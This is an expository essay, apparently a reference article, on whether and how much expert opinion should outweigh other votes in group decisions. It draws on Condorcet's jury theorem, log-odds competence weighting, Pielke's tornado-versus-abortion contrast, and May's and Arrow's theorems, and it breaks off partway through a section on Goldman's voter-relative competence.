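# Expert opinion in collective decisions that have no objective ranking of outcomes

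## What does it mean for outcomes to have an objective ranking?

Juries, city councils, central banks' interest-rate committees and whole electorates all need a rule for turning many opinions into one decision. Economists and political theorists have worked out a mathematical case for giving more say to people who know more about the matter. It assumes that one of the options is right and that knowledge makes a person more likely to pick it. Many public decisions do not obviously fit this assumption, because people want different things and have no agreed scale for comparing what they want. Political philosophers and scholars of science advice still dispute how much weight an expert's opinion should have in such decisions.

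### Doctors and diners

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan distinguishes the two situations with a pair of cases in *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*. In the first, a group of doctors must choose between treatment plans a and b. They all want to save their patient and know that exactly one of the plans will do so, but they differ in ability, in how well they know the patient, and in which plan they favor. In the second, some friends are deciding where to go for dinner, and each prefers a different restaurant.

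Suppose the doctors adopt a procedure that gives one junior member no vote. She may feel slighted, but on Mulligan's account she has no legitimate complaint as long as the procedure is an effective way of finding the plan that works. She says she wants the patient to live, so if her vote would lower the chance of that, insisting on it is irrational given her own aim. It is also wrong, because the patient would bear the risk and she owes the patient a duty of care. Such a case is plausible. With a specialist who is right 85 percent of the time and two residents who are each right 70 percent of the time, Mulligan calculates that the group does best to follow the specialist alone.

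Now suppose the friends ignore one member of their group when choosing dinner. There is no patient who might benefit from this. The dinner is meant to please the people choosing it, including the friend they ignored. That friend could fairly complain that their preference counted for nothing, which is close to the only serious complaint anyone could make about the decision.

Mulligan calls the doctors' situation collective decision-making and the friends' situation social choice, and he warns that other authors use these labels differently. Both involve a set of voters, a set of options, and each voter's ordering of the options, and both need a rule that turns the individual orderings into a single ordering for the group. They differ in how the rule is chosen. In social choice, the theorist sets out conditions that any fair and reasonable rule should meet and keeps the rules that meet them.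 One common condition, No Dictators, excludes any rule that simply copies one voter's ordering. It is a weak condition, since a rule that ignored all but two people in an electorate of 300 million would satisfy it. In collective decision-making, the theorist asks only which rule is most likely to select the correct option. A rule that copies one person's ordering may therefore be the best one available to the doctors, even though No Dictators would exclude it for the friends.

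Political theorists have a similar dispute about democracy as a whole. *Proceduralism* is the view that a fair procedure justifies a decision, whether or not the result is correct. *Epistemic democracy* is the view that democracy is justified at least partly by its tendency to reach correct decisions. Mulligan objects that both camps settle the question in the abstract and then impose their answer on politics. He would rather look at actual disagreements and ask which of his two cases they resemble. He thinks most resemble the case of the doctors, though many pluralists would disagree.

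### Ranking, measure and competence

The doctors agree that a living patient is better than a dead one. They disagree about which plan leads to which outcome, which is a question about drugs and bodies. An *objective ranking* is an ordering of outcomes from better to worse that holds regardless of what the group decides or who is asked. Such a ranking provides a *standard of correctness*, which makes a decision right or wrong independently of the procedure that produced it. If plan b will kill the patient, it is the wrong plan even if every doctor votes for it.

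The mathematics can apply without an objective ranking of outcomes if the people deciding share a goal. Suppose burglars are choosing between two ways into a bank, only one of which works, and some of them are better judges of which it is. All the reasoning about the doctors applies to them, although hardly anyone thinks that a successful burglary is objectively better than a failed one. Conversely, if there are moral truths, outcomes may have an objective ranking on which the people deciding disagree. Somebody is then right, but the group has no accepted way of telling who. Mulligan's essay draws on both objectivity and agreement. He describes collective decision-making as the framework for preferences that can be true or false, and he also says that applying it takes consensus about a goal. The doctors meet both conditions, but people arguing about abortion might have preferences that can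 be true or false without agreeing on a goal, and much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

A *common measure* is a single scale that all the decision-makers accept and that gives every option a score. The friends could make one by agreeing to keep their total walk as short as possible. Each restaurant would then have a score, one would have the best score, and the friend with a map would count as an expert. The restaurants would still have no objective ranking, since the friends could drop the rule and choose by price instead.

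*Competence* is the probability that a person picks the correct option. The Marquis de Condorcet based his 1785 jury theorem on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the theorem for jurors judging whether a defendant is guilty or whether some other factual proposition is true. If each juror has the same independent, better-than-random chance of being correct, a majority is more likely to be right than any single juror. When people choosing a restaurant simply like different food, no choice is correct, so better data could not confirm or refute a claim that someone has an 85 percent chance of choosing correctly. *Expert rule*, under which the group adopts whatever its most competent member chooses, also fails here because no member is the most competent.

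*Majority rule* can still be used when outcomes have no objective ranking. Of two options, the one with more votes wins and every vote counts the same, and none of that refers to a right answer. But the restriction to two options matters, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy No Dictators along with two other mild-looking conditions. One is that the group prefers x to y whenever every member does. The other is that the group's choice between x and y depends only on how members rank those two. So even when fairness is the only criterion, it is not always enough to determine which procedure to use.

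An *expert finding* is a statement of fact or a prediction, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. An *expert recommendation* is a view about what to do, and it combines findings with the expert's own values. *Pielke's Perspective* (2015), a collection of columns by the political scientist Roger Pielke, gives the example of a child with a fever. A doctor who answers the parent's questions about the benefits and risks of ibuprofen and acetaminophen is providing findings. If the doctor instead hands over a packet and says "give this to your child," that is a recommendation, and the doctor has already decided how to weigh the risk of a side effect against the child's comfort.

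Usually this does no harm, because doctor and parent want the same thing. When the child is deathly ill and there is no time, Pielke thinks a parent might sensibly let the doctor make the whole decision. But he also asks how the parent would view even the doctor's factual answers after learning that the doctor had received $50,000 the previous year from a company that sells ibuprofen, or belonged to a religious organization that promoted treating sick children without medicines. He calls it "stealth issue advocacy" when an expert narrows the choice while appearing to give purely technical advice, which in the terms used here means presenting a recommendation as a finding.

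### The tornado and the abortion vote

Pielke is better known for a thought experiment that moves the contrast from a doctor's office into politics. It comes from his book *The Honest Broker*, and American Scientist (2008) retells it in a review. The reader imagines sitting in an auditorium with 50 other people when someone shouts that a tornado is approaching. The group must decide whether to stay put or go down to the basement. The reader then imagines that the same group must decide whether to permit abortion in their community.

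In the first scene everyone wants to survive, so the group needs to know when, where and how hard the tornado will strike. In *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, on Pannell Discussions, the economist David Pannell gives a version in which the group chooses between a reasonably safe basement and a proper tornado shelter some distance away. The shelter is completely safe, but anyone the storm catches on the way there will probably die. A good forecast of the tornado's path and timing nearly settles the choice, because people should leave for the shelter if they have an hour and go down to the basement if they have only two minutes. Someone who argued for the basement can change his mind after hearing the forecast without giving up anything he cares about.

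Pielke holds that in the second scene, no amount of new knowledge could bring the two sides to agree. Facts about medical complications, or about what happens in communities that ban abortion, might still change some people's minds. But two people could accept every such fact and still vote against each other, one because she thinks killing a fetus is wrong and the other because he thinks the woman's choice comes first. A decision is a *contest of values* if people would still disagree about it even if they agreed on all the facts. Pannell expects that when a scientist offers a relevant fact in such a debate, one side will use it to support a position it already held.

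Pielke also listed contrasts between the two kinds of politics, which Pannell Discussions reproduces. In tornado politics, people use information to evaluate the alternatives and want a comprehensive analysis, while in abortion politics they use it to justify decisions they have already made and want a selective one. He also calls the first kind rational and the second emotional, which confuses the structure of a dispute with the mood of the people in it. Two philosophers can argue about abortion calmly and logically from different premises, and a crowd can panic in front of a tornado. The cases differ in whether settling the facts would settle the decision, however calm or angry the participants are. Pielke does not rank one kind of politics above the other.

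Shared values only partly explain why the tornado case is easy. In *Values*, the chapter of the book that contains the thought experiment, Pielke (2007) ties the role of science to two conditions, consensus on values and low uncertainty. *Devaluing Science*, a discussion of his argument in The New Atlantis, adds that the number of policy options must be limited. When these conditions hold, science can sometimes identify the best policy. Pielke uses the term "linear model" for the belief that policymaking generally works this way, with agreement on the science leading to agreement on policy. He thinks this belief misleads scientists about most political issues.

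The reviewer in American Scientist objects that the line between the two kinds of politics shifts over time. Knowledge now constrains some choices that people once treated as matters of lifestyle or values. Biology has shown that skin color does not track significant differences in ability or behavior, which removed a justification for racial discrimination. Climate science has made some habits of burning carbon look like harmful conduct. Technology can also move the line. By 2008, new ways of reprogramming cells promised to ease the dispute over embryonic stem cells by offering a method to which fewer people objected.

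These are good examples, but they show different things. The biology of race undermined a factual premise that some people had used to defend discrimination. Others would have discriminated without it, so the old dispute must have been partly about facts and partly about values. Cell reprogramming didn't change anyone's views about embryos, but it added an option that both sides could accept. Both examples are compatible with the distinction between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values, though the objection does show that it is a mistake to classify a whole issue permanently as one kind or the other. Even in the auditorium, a father whose daughter is across town may rank the outcomes differently from his neighbors, and may go out into the storm even though he understands the forecast.

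### A grid from 1959

Pielke's two scenes are extremes, and his two conditions, consensus on values and low uncertainty, can vary separately. Nearly fifty years earlier, the organizational sociologist James Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden (1959) had used two very similar conditions in a chapter of *Comparative Studies in Administration*. They asked whether the members of a group agree about which outcomes they prefer, and whether they agree about what causes what. They matched each of the four possible combinations with a way of deciding.

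| | Members agree on the goals | Members disagree on the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Members agree on the causes** | Computation by specialists | Compromise in a representative body |
| **Members disagree on the causes** | Majority judgment | "Inspiration" |

When a group knows what it wants and what each option would bring about, it can leave the decision to trained staff, who work out the answer, though that may be hard. When members share a goal but nobody can prove which option will reach it, they have to rely on their judgment, so they go with the majority view. When members agree on what each option would bring about but want different results, they have to bargain, and they need a body where each faction is represented. When they agree on neither the goal nor the effects of each option, no orderly method fits. Such a group will often avoid the issue, and if it does act, it may be because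 a leader has offered a new aim that members can rally behind.

Thompson and Tuden put majority judgment on the left-hand side of the grid, where people share a goal, although the example of the friends and their restaurants might suggest that voting belongs on the right, where people want different things. The doctors belong in the same cell as majority judgment, since they share a goal and dispute the means, yet Mulligan would have them follow the specialist. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Mulligan's calculation requires a figure for each doctor's competence. A group that cannot tell its better judges from its worse ones has no basis for unequal votes, so equal votes are a sensible default.

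The grid prescribes compromise for conflicts over goals. Even if nobody's opinion deserves extra weight, it does not follow that 51 percent of the group should get everything it wants. A vote between two options registers which side is larger, while bargaining can also take account of how much each side cares and can turn up a third option. The review in American Scientist gives the example of Britain's Warnock Commission, which set a 14-day limit in its 1984 report on research using human embryos. Researchers may experiment on embryos under state regulation before that age, but not after it. The reviewer credits the commission with a politically acceptable boundary and counts this as a case in which experts served the public by narrowing the choice. Embryologists could tell the commission what happens in an embryo around the fourteenth day, but their science could not establish that research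 should stop then. The limit worked because people with different views of embryos were prepared to live with it.

### Three versions of the thesis

Some people claim that when outcomes have no objective ranking, an expert's opinion should count for no more than anyone else's. Some of them may mean a much stronger claim than others.

Experts can know facts that matter to a decision even when its outcomes have no objective ranking. When a group of friends chooses where to have dinner, the friend who has eaten at all the restaurants knows which one is noisy and which has nothing for a vegetarian, and the others would be foolish not to ask. The strongest version of the opposing view, that experts know nothing relevant to such decisions, is therefore hard to believe. To defend it, one would have to find decisions in which facts make no difference to what anybody wants.

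A more moderate view is that experts' findings help everyone, whatever their values, but their recommendations carry no special weight. The well-traveled friend should tell the others what she knows and then cast one vote. Pannell takes roughly this position when he writes that science "can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values." Its weak point is that it assumes findings are free of values. The reviewer in American Scientist disagrees because collecting and codifying information is itself "value-laden." In one of his columns, Pielke cites an example from Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, in which plant geneticists who work on raising crop yields see the risks of genetically modified crops differently from ecologists who work on protecting natural systems. If both groups report a finding about "risk," they have already made different choices about which harms to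 count.

The third, graded version holds that an expert's advantage shrinks as her values move away from those of the people she advises. It differs from the moderate version in how it treats recommendations. If the well-traveled friend has almost exactly my tastes, I do well to follow her recommendation, which saves me from weighing up noise, price and menu myself. If she loves offal and I can't stand it, I should take her facts and ignore her advice. At some point between these two cases, her recommendation stops being better than my own guess, and the graded version isn't useful until someone works out where that point is.

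Philosophers and scholars of science advice dispute all three versions of the thesis, and some dispute its starting point. If Mulligan is right about politics, conflicts of values are rare or only apparent, so the thesis applies to few decisions. Each version is consistent with giving experts extra weight in the doctors' case. How much extra weight they should get depends on their competences and can be calculated with a formula.

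## When there is a right answer, how much more should an expert's vote count?

The formula grew out of Condorcet's jury theorem, which covers the simpler case of two options, one of them correct, and voters who are all equally competent and better than chance. Their votes must also be independent, so knowing whether one voter was right gives no clue about whether another was. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its probability of being right rises toward certainty as an odd-sized group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8 percent of the time, in a group of 25 about 85 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent.

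The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares voters to tosses of a coin that leans toward the truth. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the share of correct votes in a very large group will be close to 60 percent, which gives the correct option a majority. That explains why very large groups do well, but not why adding a few voters helps. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give a formula for the effect of adding two voters. The two can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. They correct a wrong decision if the correct side was one vote behind and both of them are right, and they overturn a right decision if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. When voters are right 60 percent of the time, the correct side is 1.5 times as likely to be one vote ahead as one behind, but the two new voters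 are 2.25 times as likely to be both right as both wrong. They are therefore more likely to correct a wrong decision than to overturn a right one. If voters are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

The economist Peyton Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers a vote of 55 to 45 between two options, one of them correct, by people who are each right 60 percent of the time. This result is about 58 times as probable if the 55 are right as it is if the 45 are right. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. Forty-five votes on each side cancel, so only the lead of ten votes matters, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58.

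### Weighing unequal votes

When voters differ in competence, their votes move the odds by different amounts. Suppose that options a and b are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that a voter with competence p then votes for a. If a is correct, the chance that she would vote this way was p. If b is correct, it was 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in the light of evidence, her vote multiplies the odds on a by p/(1 − p). A vote for b divides them by the same quantity. If the votes are independent, the group can go through them one at a time, and the final odds on a are:

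(the product of p/(1 − p) over everyone who voted for a) ÷ (the product of p/(1 − p) over everyone who voted for b)

The group should choose a if this number is greater than one. Logarithms turn the products into sums, so the same rule amounts to giving each voter the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p))

and choosing the option with the larger total.

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) both proved that no other rule gives such a group a better chance of being right. Grofman and colleagues present the result as a corollary of Bayes' theorem and note that it had already appeared in other fields, for example in a 1961 dissertation on making digital systems reliable.

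A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because his vote is evidence against the answer he picks. With natural logarithms, a competence of 60 percent gives a weight of 0.41, 90 percent gives 2.20, and 99 percent gives 4.60. Another base would rescale all the weights together and change no decision. A voter's weight depends only on her own competence, so it stays the same from one committee to the next. Her power can still change a great deal because it also depends on the other members' weights, and a voter who decides every outcome in one group may have no influence in another.

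The derivation also assumes that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Shapley and Grofman consider a group that is reluctant to amend its constitution. Such a group should require more than half of the total weight to make a change, but the individual weights stay the same.

### The doctors again

Mulligan's two residents, who are each right 70 percent of the time, have a weight of 0.847 each, and the specialist, who is right 85 percent of the time, has a weight of 1.735. Even when both residents oppose the specialist, their combined weight of 1.694 is slightly less than the specialist's. They can never change the result, so the best rule for this group is expert rule. The specialist alone is right 85.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent for a majority of the three.

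Following the specialist alone beats majority rule by only three patients in a thousand. When both residents disagree with the specialist, the specialist is right 51 percent of the time. If the residents were right 71 percent of the time instead of 70, majority rule would be better, with an accuracy of 85.4 percent. With these numbers, Mulligan's charge against a resident who insists on her vote holds only if someone knows the doctors' competences to within about a percentage point. The charge is stronger when the specialist is much more accurate than the residents. If the specialist were right 95 percent of the time, giving the same two residents equal votes would lower the group's accuracy to 88.9 percent.

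The table compares the three rules for several groups. The two small groups in the middle rows and the five-member group come from Shapley and Grofman.

| Competences in the group (%) | Most competent member decides | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 85 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| 55, 60, 70 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| 65, 60, 70 | 70.0 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| 90, 90, 60, 60, 60 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 92.7 |

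Raising one member's accuracy from 55 to 65 percent changes the best rule for the second group from expert rule to majority rule. For the last group, neither rule is best. Young describes this group as the board of a central bank, whose members vote to raise interest rates if they expect inflation to exceed the bank's target. The two stronger members should each have about 5.4 times the weight of a weaker one. With these weights, the two stronger members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Although the weaker members are right only 60 percent of the time, the group does better by counting their votes than by following one of its best members alone.

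### How many laypeople equal one specialist?

Suppose a patient could consult either the specialist or a crowd of independent laypeople who are each right 60 percent of the time. A majority of 25 laypeople is right 84.6 percent of the time and a majority of 27 is right 85.5 percent of the time, so 27 is the smallest odd number of laypeople at least as reliable as the specialist. If each layperson were right only 55 percent of the time, the crowd would need a little over a hundred people.

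When the specialist votes alongside the laypeople, her vote should count about 4.3 times as much as a layperson's (a weight of 1.735 against 0.405), not 27 times as much. She should prevail when the laypeople are nearly evenly divided, but a lead of five laypeople against her should overrule her. The two figures differ because a majority among 27 laypeople is usually narrow. Most of their votes cancel out, and the remaining lead is often small enough for one well-informed vote to reverse.

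Combining the specialist with the 27 laypeople works better than choosing between them. With log-odds weights, the group of 28 is right about 91.3 percent of the time, compared with about 87.7 percent if everyone has one vote and a coin toss settles ties. An expert can add little to a crowd large enough to be almost always right on its own. Grofman and colleagues reported from work in progress that in large groups, the optimal weights seem to improve little on equal votes.

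A crowd also uses more time than one specialist, and the theorem favors larger groups partly because it ignores the time people need to become competent. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, compare one person who studies a problem for a fixed number of hours with three people who divide those hours between them. In their simplest model, everyone starts with a 50 percent chance of being right, and that chance rises steadily with study. The three do better than the one only if each of them learns more than twice as fast as the person working alone, which might happen if they teach one another.

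### Voters who make the same mistakes

The figure of 27 depends heavily on the votes being independent. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another, but it can't remove the influences they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence, concepts, methods, and even distractions such as noise or heat among these. If a witness lies convincingly, for example, the jurors will tend to make the same mistake.

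Suppose the publicly available evidence is sound in four cases out of five and misleading in the rest. Laypeople are right two-thirds of the time when it is sound and one-third of the time when it is misleading, or 60 percent of the time overall. As a group of them grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right when the evidence is sound and almost certain to be wrong when it is misleading. A majority vote among 27 laypeople is right only about 78 percent of the time. Adding more people can never raise that above 80 percent, so the group can't match the specialist's 85 percent.

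A single influential person can do even more harm. Grofman and colleagues describe a large group in which everyone, including an opinion leader, has a 60 percent chance of being right, and each follower has a 20 percent chance of copying the leader. Followers are then right 68 percent of the time when the leader is right but only 48 percent of the time when the leader is wrong, so the majority almost always sides with the leader. The group's decision is therefore right about 60 percent of the time, no more often than one person's.

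The votes of ten specialists who trained in the same school and rely on the same studies may be worth far less than ten independent votes, so correlation between votes weakens the case for a panel of experts as well as for a crowd. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters who tend to err together into blocs, estimating each bloc's reliability, and weighting each bloc as if it were a single voter.

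Adding voters can make a majority more likely to be right even if their votes are not perfectly independent. Arrhenius and Markström explain that a version of Condorcet's jury theorem still holds as long as the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. Negative correlation, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong, improves the majority's chances. A group therefore has a reason to recruit people who think differently, even if they are no more competent than its existing members.

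### Estimating competence without an answer key

The log-odds rule requires an estimate of how likely each voter is to be right. This is easy to get when votes can be checked against a known answer, as with a multiple-choice exam or a forecast of tomorrow's gold price. Committees and courts usually have only a record of who voted for what. Grofman and colleagues proposed using the majority as a stand-in for the truth, so that a voter who has often agreed with the majority gets a higher weight.

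Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, in *Beyond Condorcet*, point out that this method can undermine itself. Once the group has assigned the new weights, they may reverse some of the majority decisions that produced them. Their solution is to repeat the calculation:

1. Start with a rough estimate of each voter's competence.
2. Use the log-odds rule to calculate how likely each option was to be correct in every past decision.
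3. Re-estimate each voter's competence from how well her votes match those probabilities.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

A simulation with five voters and ten decisions illustrates the method. Two of the voters are right 92 percent of the time, two are right close to 50 percent of the time, and one is right only 20 percent of the time. Majority rule gets six decisions right, as does a single round of scoring voters by their agreement with the majority. The repeated calculation gets all ten right. It identifies the voter who is usually wrong and treats his votes as evidence for the opposite option.

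In larger simulations with competences spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, majority rule was right about 69 percent of the time, while the repeated calculation was right about 94 percent of the time with a record of 100 decisions. These conditions favor the repeated calculation because almost half of the voters do worse than a coin toss, and few real committees have so many members who are reliably wrong. When the researchers removed only the very worst voters, by spreading competences between 10 and 100 percent, large groups were almost always right under majority rule too.

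A record of votes alone, however long, also cannot distinguish a group of good judges from a group of consistently bad ones. If the calculation swaps the right and wrong answer in every past decision and replaces each competence p with 1 − p, the result fits the record just as well. Baharad and colleagues choose between the two solutions by adding the modest assumption that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

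### Voters who leave it to others

Voters may do some of the weighting themselves. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) models an election in which every citizen wants the better of two policies and knows how reliable her own opinion is. Voting is no burden, and every vote counts the same. Many citizens in the model still stay home, including some whose opinions are slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

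A single vote matters only when the other votes are tied or differ by one. Since the other voters are right more often than not, the better policy is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind. A mistaken vote is therefore more likely to change the result than a correct one. A citizen who isn't confident enough in her own opinion to make up for this helps more by abstaining. If citizens' chances of being right are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, those below about 71 percent abstain, and 59 percent of a large electorate votes. The average is 75 percent, so some citizens with below-average knowledge still vote, even though many others know more.

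McMurray shows that this level of turnout is also best for the group. Abstention roughly substitutes for log-odds weights, because each citizen chooses a weight of one or zero and no official has to measure anybody's competence. This weakens the argument for giving experts extra votes by law. It also means that a layperson who would get a small positive weight under the ideal rule may do better to abstain if her only alternative is a full vote.

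However, the model makes strong assumptions about citizens. They must judge their own competence correctly, and the laboratory studies McMurray cites disagree on whether people reason about their votes in this way. They must also share an aim, because a citizen who suspects that better-informed voters want something different has no reason to leave the decision to them.

### When there are more than two options

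With three or more options, majorities can contradict one another, so that every option loses to some other. In an example that Young adapts from Condorcet, 60 voters compare three ways to reduce crime: hiring police, lengthening prison sentences and training ex-convicts. Hiring police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training by 42 to 18, and training beats hiring police by 35 to 25.

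If the voters want different things, this is the kind of deadlock that makes Arrow's theorem troublesome. Young supposes instead that they all want the policy that cuts crime most per dollar, so there is a true ranking, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of putting any two policies in the right order. Some of the majorities must then be mistaken, and the group can work out which mistake is most likely.

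The method estimates the right ranking by counting the votes that agree with each possible ranking. The ranking with sentences first, training second and police third agrees with 104 votes: 42 for sentences over training, 35 for training over police and 27 for sentences over police. The runner-up, with police first, sentences second and training last, has 100, and no other ranking has more than 94. The best estimate therefore overrules the narrowest of the three majorities, which put police ahead of sentences. If voters are right about each pair 60 percent of the time, these votes are about five times as probable if the first ranking is correct as if the second is.

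Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is not always the most likely to be the best, contrary to what Condorcet thought. Borda's rule, which gives each option points according to its position on every ballot, is sometimes a better guide to the single best option. A group that wants the option most likely to be best may therefore need a different rule from one that wants the full ranking most likely to be correct.

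In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) started with existing voting rules and asked whether any assumption about voters' errors would make a rule's result the one most likely to be correct, provided that voters err independently and in the same way. They found such an assumption for every rule that awards points by position, including Borda's rule and plurality voting. Suppose each extra point a position carries doubles the probability that a voter puts the best option there. Multiplying the probabilities across voters then amounts to adding up the points, so the option with the highest score is the most likely to be the best.

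Other rules fail a simple test. If two separate groups of ballots each make option a the most likely winner, all the ballots together must too. Bucklin's rule counts first choices, then first and second choices, and so on until an option has a majority. Conitzer and Sandholm found two groups of ballots that each elect a under this rule but elect b when combined, so the rule cannot be an estimate of this kind. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, can serve as an estimate of a full ranking but not of a winner alone.

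These results can help a group choose a voting rule if it already knows there is a correct answer, but they can't help it find out whether there is one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if errors need not be independent, every voting rule gives the best estimate of a correct outcome under some assumption. The friends could count their restaurant votes by Borda's rule, using the same arithmetic as they would to estimate a correct answer, but that would not make any restaurant objectively the best.

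### The probability in the formula

The same caution applies to the method for estimating competence from records. Suppose that 60 members of a council always vote for lower taxes and the other 40 always vote for better services. The repeated calculation, starting from agreement with the majority, would rate the first group as always right and the second as always wrong. It would then count the second group's votes against the side they voted for. Baharad and colleagues suggest using their method for compromises between conflicting values too, although they admit that negative weights would face political and cultural difficulties. A more basic problem is that the ratings in this council would measure which bloc members belong to rather than their competence.

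Shapley and Grofman anticipate the objection that competence may be undefined. They reply that even without a correct choice, one can define "correct" as whatever an infinitely large voting population would choose by majority. Every formula then still applies, but a person is now competent to the extent that she votes as most people would, so a pollster may deserve more weight than a doctor. This standard is sensible for a committee trying to guess what the public wants, but it gives no reason to defer to someone who knows more about the subject.

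The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a jury theorem could also use a standard of correctness that a society agreed on before the vote. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have any correct answers, and some versions of the theorem allow a different correct answer for each voter. But Condorcet's theorem, the log-odds weights, the comparison of 27 laypeople with a specialist and the ranking of crime policies all use a probability of being correct.

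The probability p that a voter picks the right answer is hard to measure for the doctors. It does not exist for the friends choosing a restaurant, so log(p/(1 − p)) has no value for them. Setting everyone's p to one half would not justify equal votes, because that value describes people who are guessing at a right answer. When there is no right answer, the formula supports neither equal votes nor extra votes for experts.

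## What is left of expertise when people want different things?

Three friends, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pizzeria. Cleo has eaten at both, and Ana proposes giving her an extra vote. The argument that worked for the medical specialist fails here at its first step. If the friends simply have different tastes, neither restaurant is the right choice, so Cleo's vote cannot be better evidence of which one is right.

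The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the facts that make an option correct to be independent of who is in the group, how they deliberate and how they count votes. Without this requirement, the friends could supply the missing standard by declaring that the right restaurant is whichever one the group chooses, and the right answer would then depend on the voting rule. If Cleo had all the votes, she would always be right and would seem to have earned her power, but the same would be true of Ben if he had them.

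When no facts make one outcome better than another, greater accuracy cannot justify giving some people's votes more weight. Equal voting needs a separate justification, and the mathematician Kenneth May gave one in 1952.

### May's argument for equal votes

May considered rules for choosing between two options, A and B. A rule takes everyone's vote and returns A, B or a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his four conditions:

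- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters trade ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move to an option and nobody moves away from it, that option does not lose ground, and if there was a tie, it now wins.

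May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option can matter. If 100 voters split 50 to 50 and all of them switch sides, the count stays the same, so the result must stay the same too. Under neutrality, switching sides would reverse any win, so the result must be a tie. If one voter then moves from B to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A stays the winner as more voters switch to A. The same reasoning applies to B.

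Expert rule violates anonymity, and so do log-odds weights whenever they change a result. A rule that requires two-thirds of a jury to convict violates neutrality, though a presumption of innocence may justify the violation. None of the conditions refers to a right answer, so the theorem applies to the friends as well as the doctors.

However, May assumed anonymity rather than deriving it. Among the doctors, insisting on it can lead to a patient's death. Among the friends it does no such harm, but to call it fair, one must also believe that nobody's wishes matter more than anybody else's. If it is Ben's birthday and the others want him to choose, they are rejecting anonymity for the evening, and no theorem shows that they are making a mistake. People who accept political equality can learn from May's result which rule they are committed to when there are two options.

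List and Goodin (2001) point out in *Epistemic Democracy* that both camps in democratic theory recommend majority rule when there are two options. People who want correct decisions can appeal to Condorcet, and people who want fair ones can appeal to May. The two camps no longer agree when there are more than two options.

### A third restaurant

Suppose the friends add a curry house to their list and rank the three restaurants as follows.

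| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | Thai | Pizza | Curry |
| **Second choice** | Pizza | Curry | Thai |
| **Third choice** | Curry | Thai | Pizza |

Ana and Cleo prefer Thai to pizza, Ana and Ben prefer pizza to curry, and Ben and Cleo prefer curry to Thai. Every restaurant loses to another by two votes to one. If the friends vote on two restaurants and then vote between the winner and the third, the restaurant left out of the first vote will win. The person who sets the order of the votes can therefore decide where everyone eats.

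When the 60 voters in Young's example produced a cycle like this over crime policies, at least one of the majorities had to be mistaken, and the group could estimate which. Here all three friends may know exactly what they will enjoy, and nobody has made a mistake, because there is no true ranking for a better method to recover.

Changing the voting rule will not remove the difficulty in general because, by Arrow's theorem, every rule for ranking three or more options breaks at least one of his conditions. He required that a group that ranks x above y and y above z also rank x above z. Majority voting on each pair can violate this requirement, as it does for the three friends. Borda's points always give a ranking, possibly with ties, but the order of Thai and pizza can depend on where people put curry, which Arrow's conditions also forbid.

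Robert Goodin and Christian List showed in 2006 that if voters only name a favorite, a version of May's argument leads to plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the result is a three-way tie.

When voting fails, Arrow's theorem gives no reason to prefer a knowledgeable dictator to an ignorant one, because the group's problem was disagreement rather than a lack of knowledge. Letting Cleo decide would produce a consistent ranking, but so would letting Ana or Ben decide. Drawing lots would break the deadlock just as well and would give each friend an equal chance. A panel of experts could face the same problem, since three nutritionists with the rankings in the table would produce the same majority cycle.

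The political scientist William Riker interpreted Arrow's theorem as a proof that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings alone contain too little information for good collective decisions, and that a group may also need to know how well off each option would leave people. Neither conclusion is a reason to give experts more votes. But if Cleo knows that the curry house is closed on Mondays, she can still help by reducing the three options to two, and Thai then beats pizza.

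### A right answer for each voter

So far the friends have known what they like. But Ben, who is allergic to peanuts, might vote for the Thai restaurant without realizing that its kitchen puts them in everything. He would be mistaken about what is good for him, even if no restaurant is right for the group.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman built an account of elections on this idea. *What Should the Voter Know* describes him as holding that the core question each voter needs to answer is which of two candidates would produce better results from her own point of view. The true answer may differ between voters. Competence can then be defined again, as the probability that a voter picks the option that is better for her.

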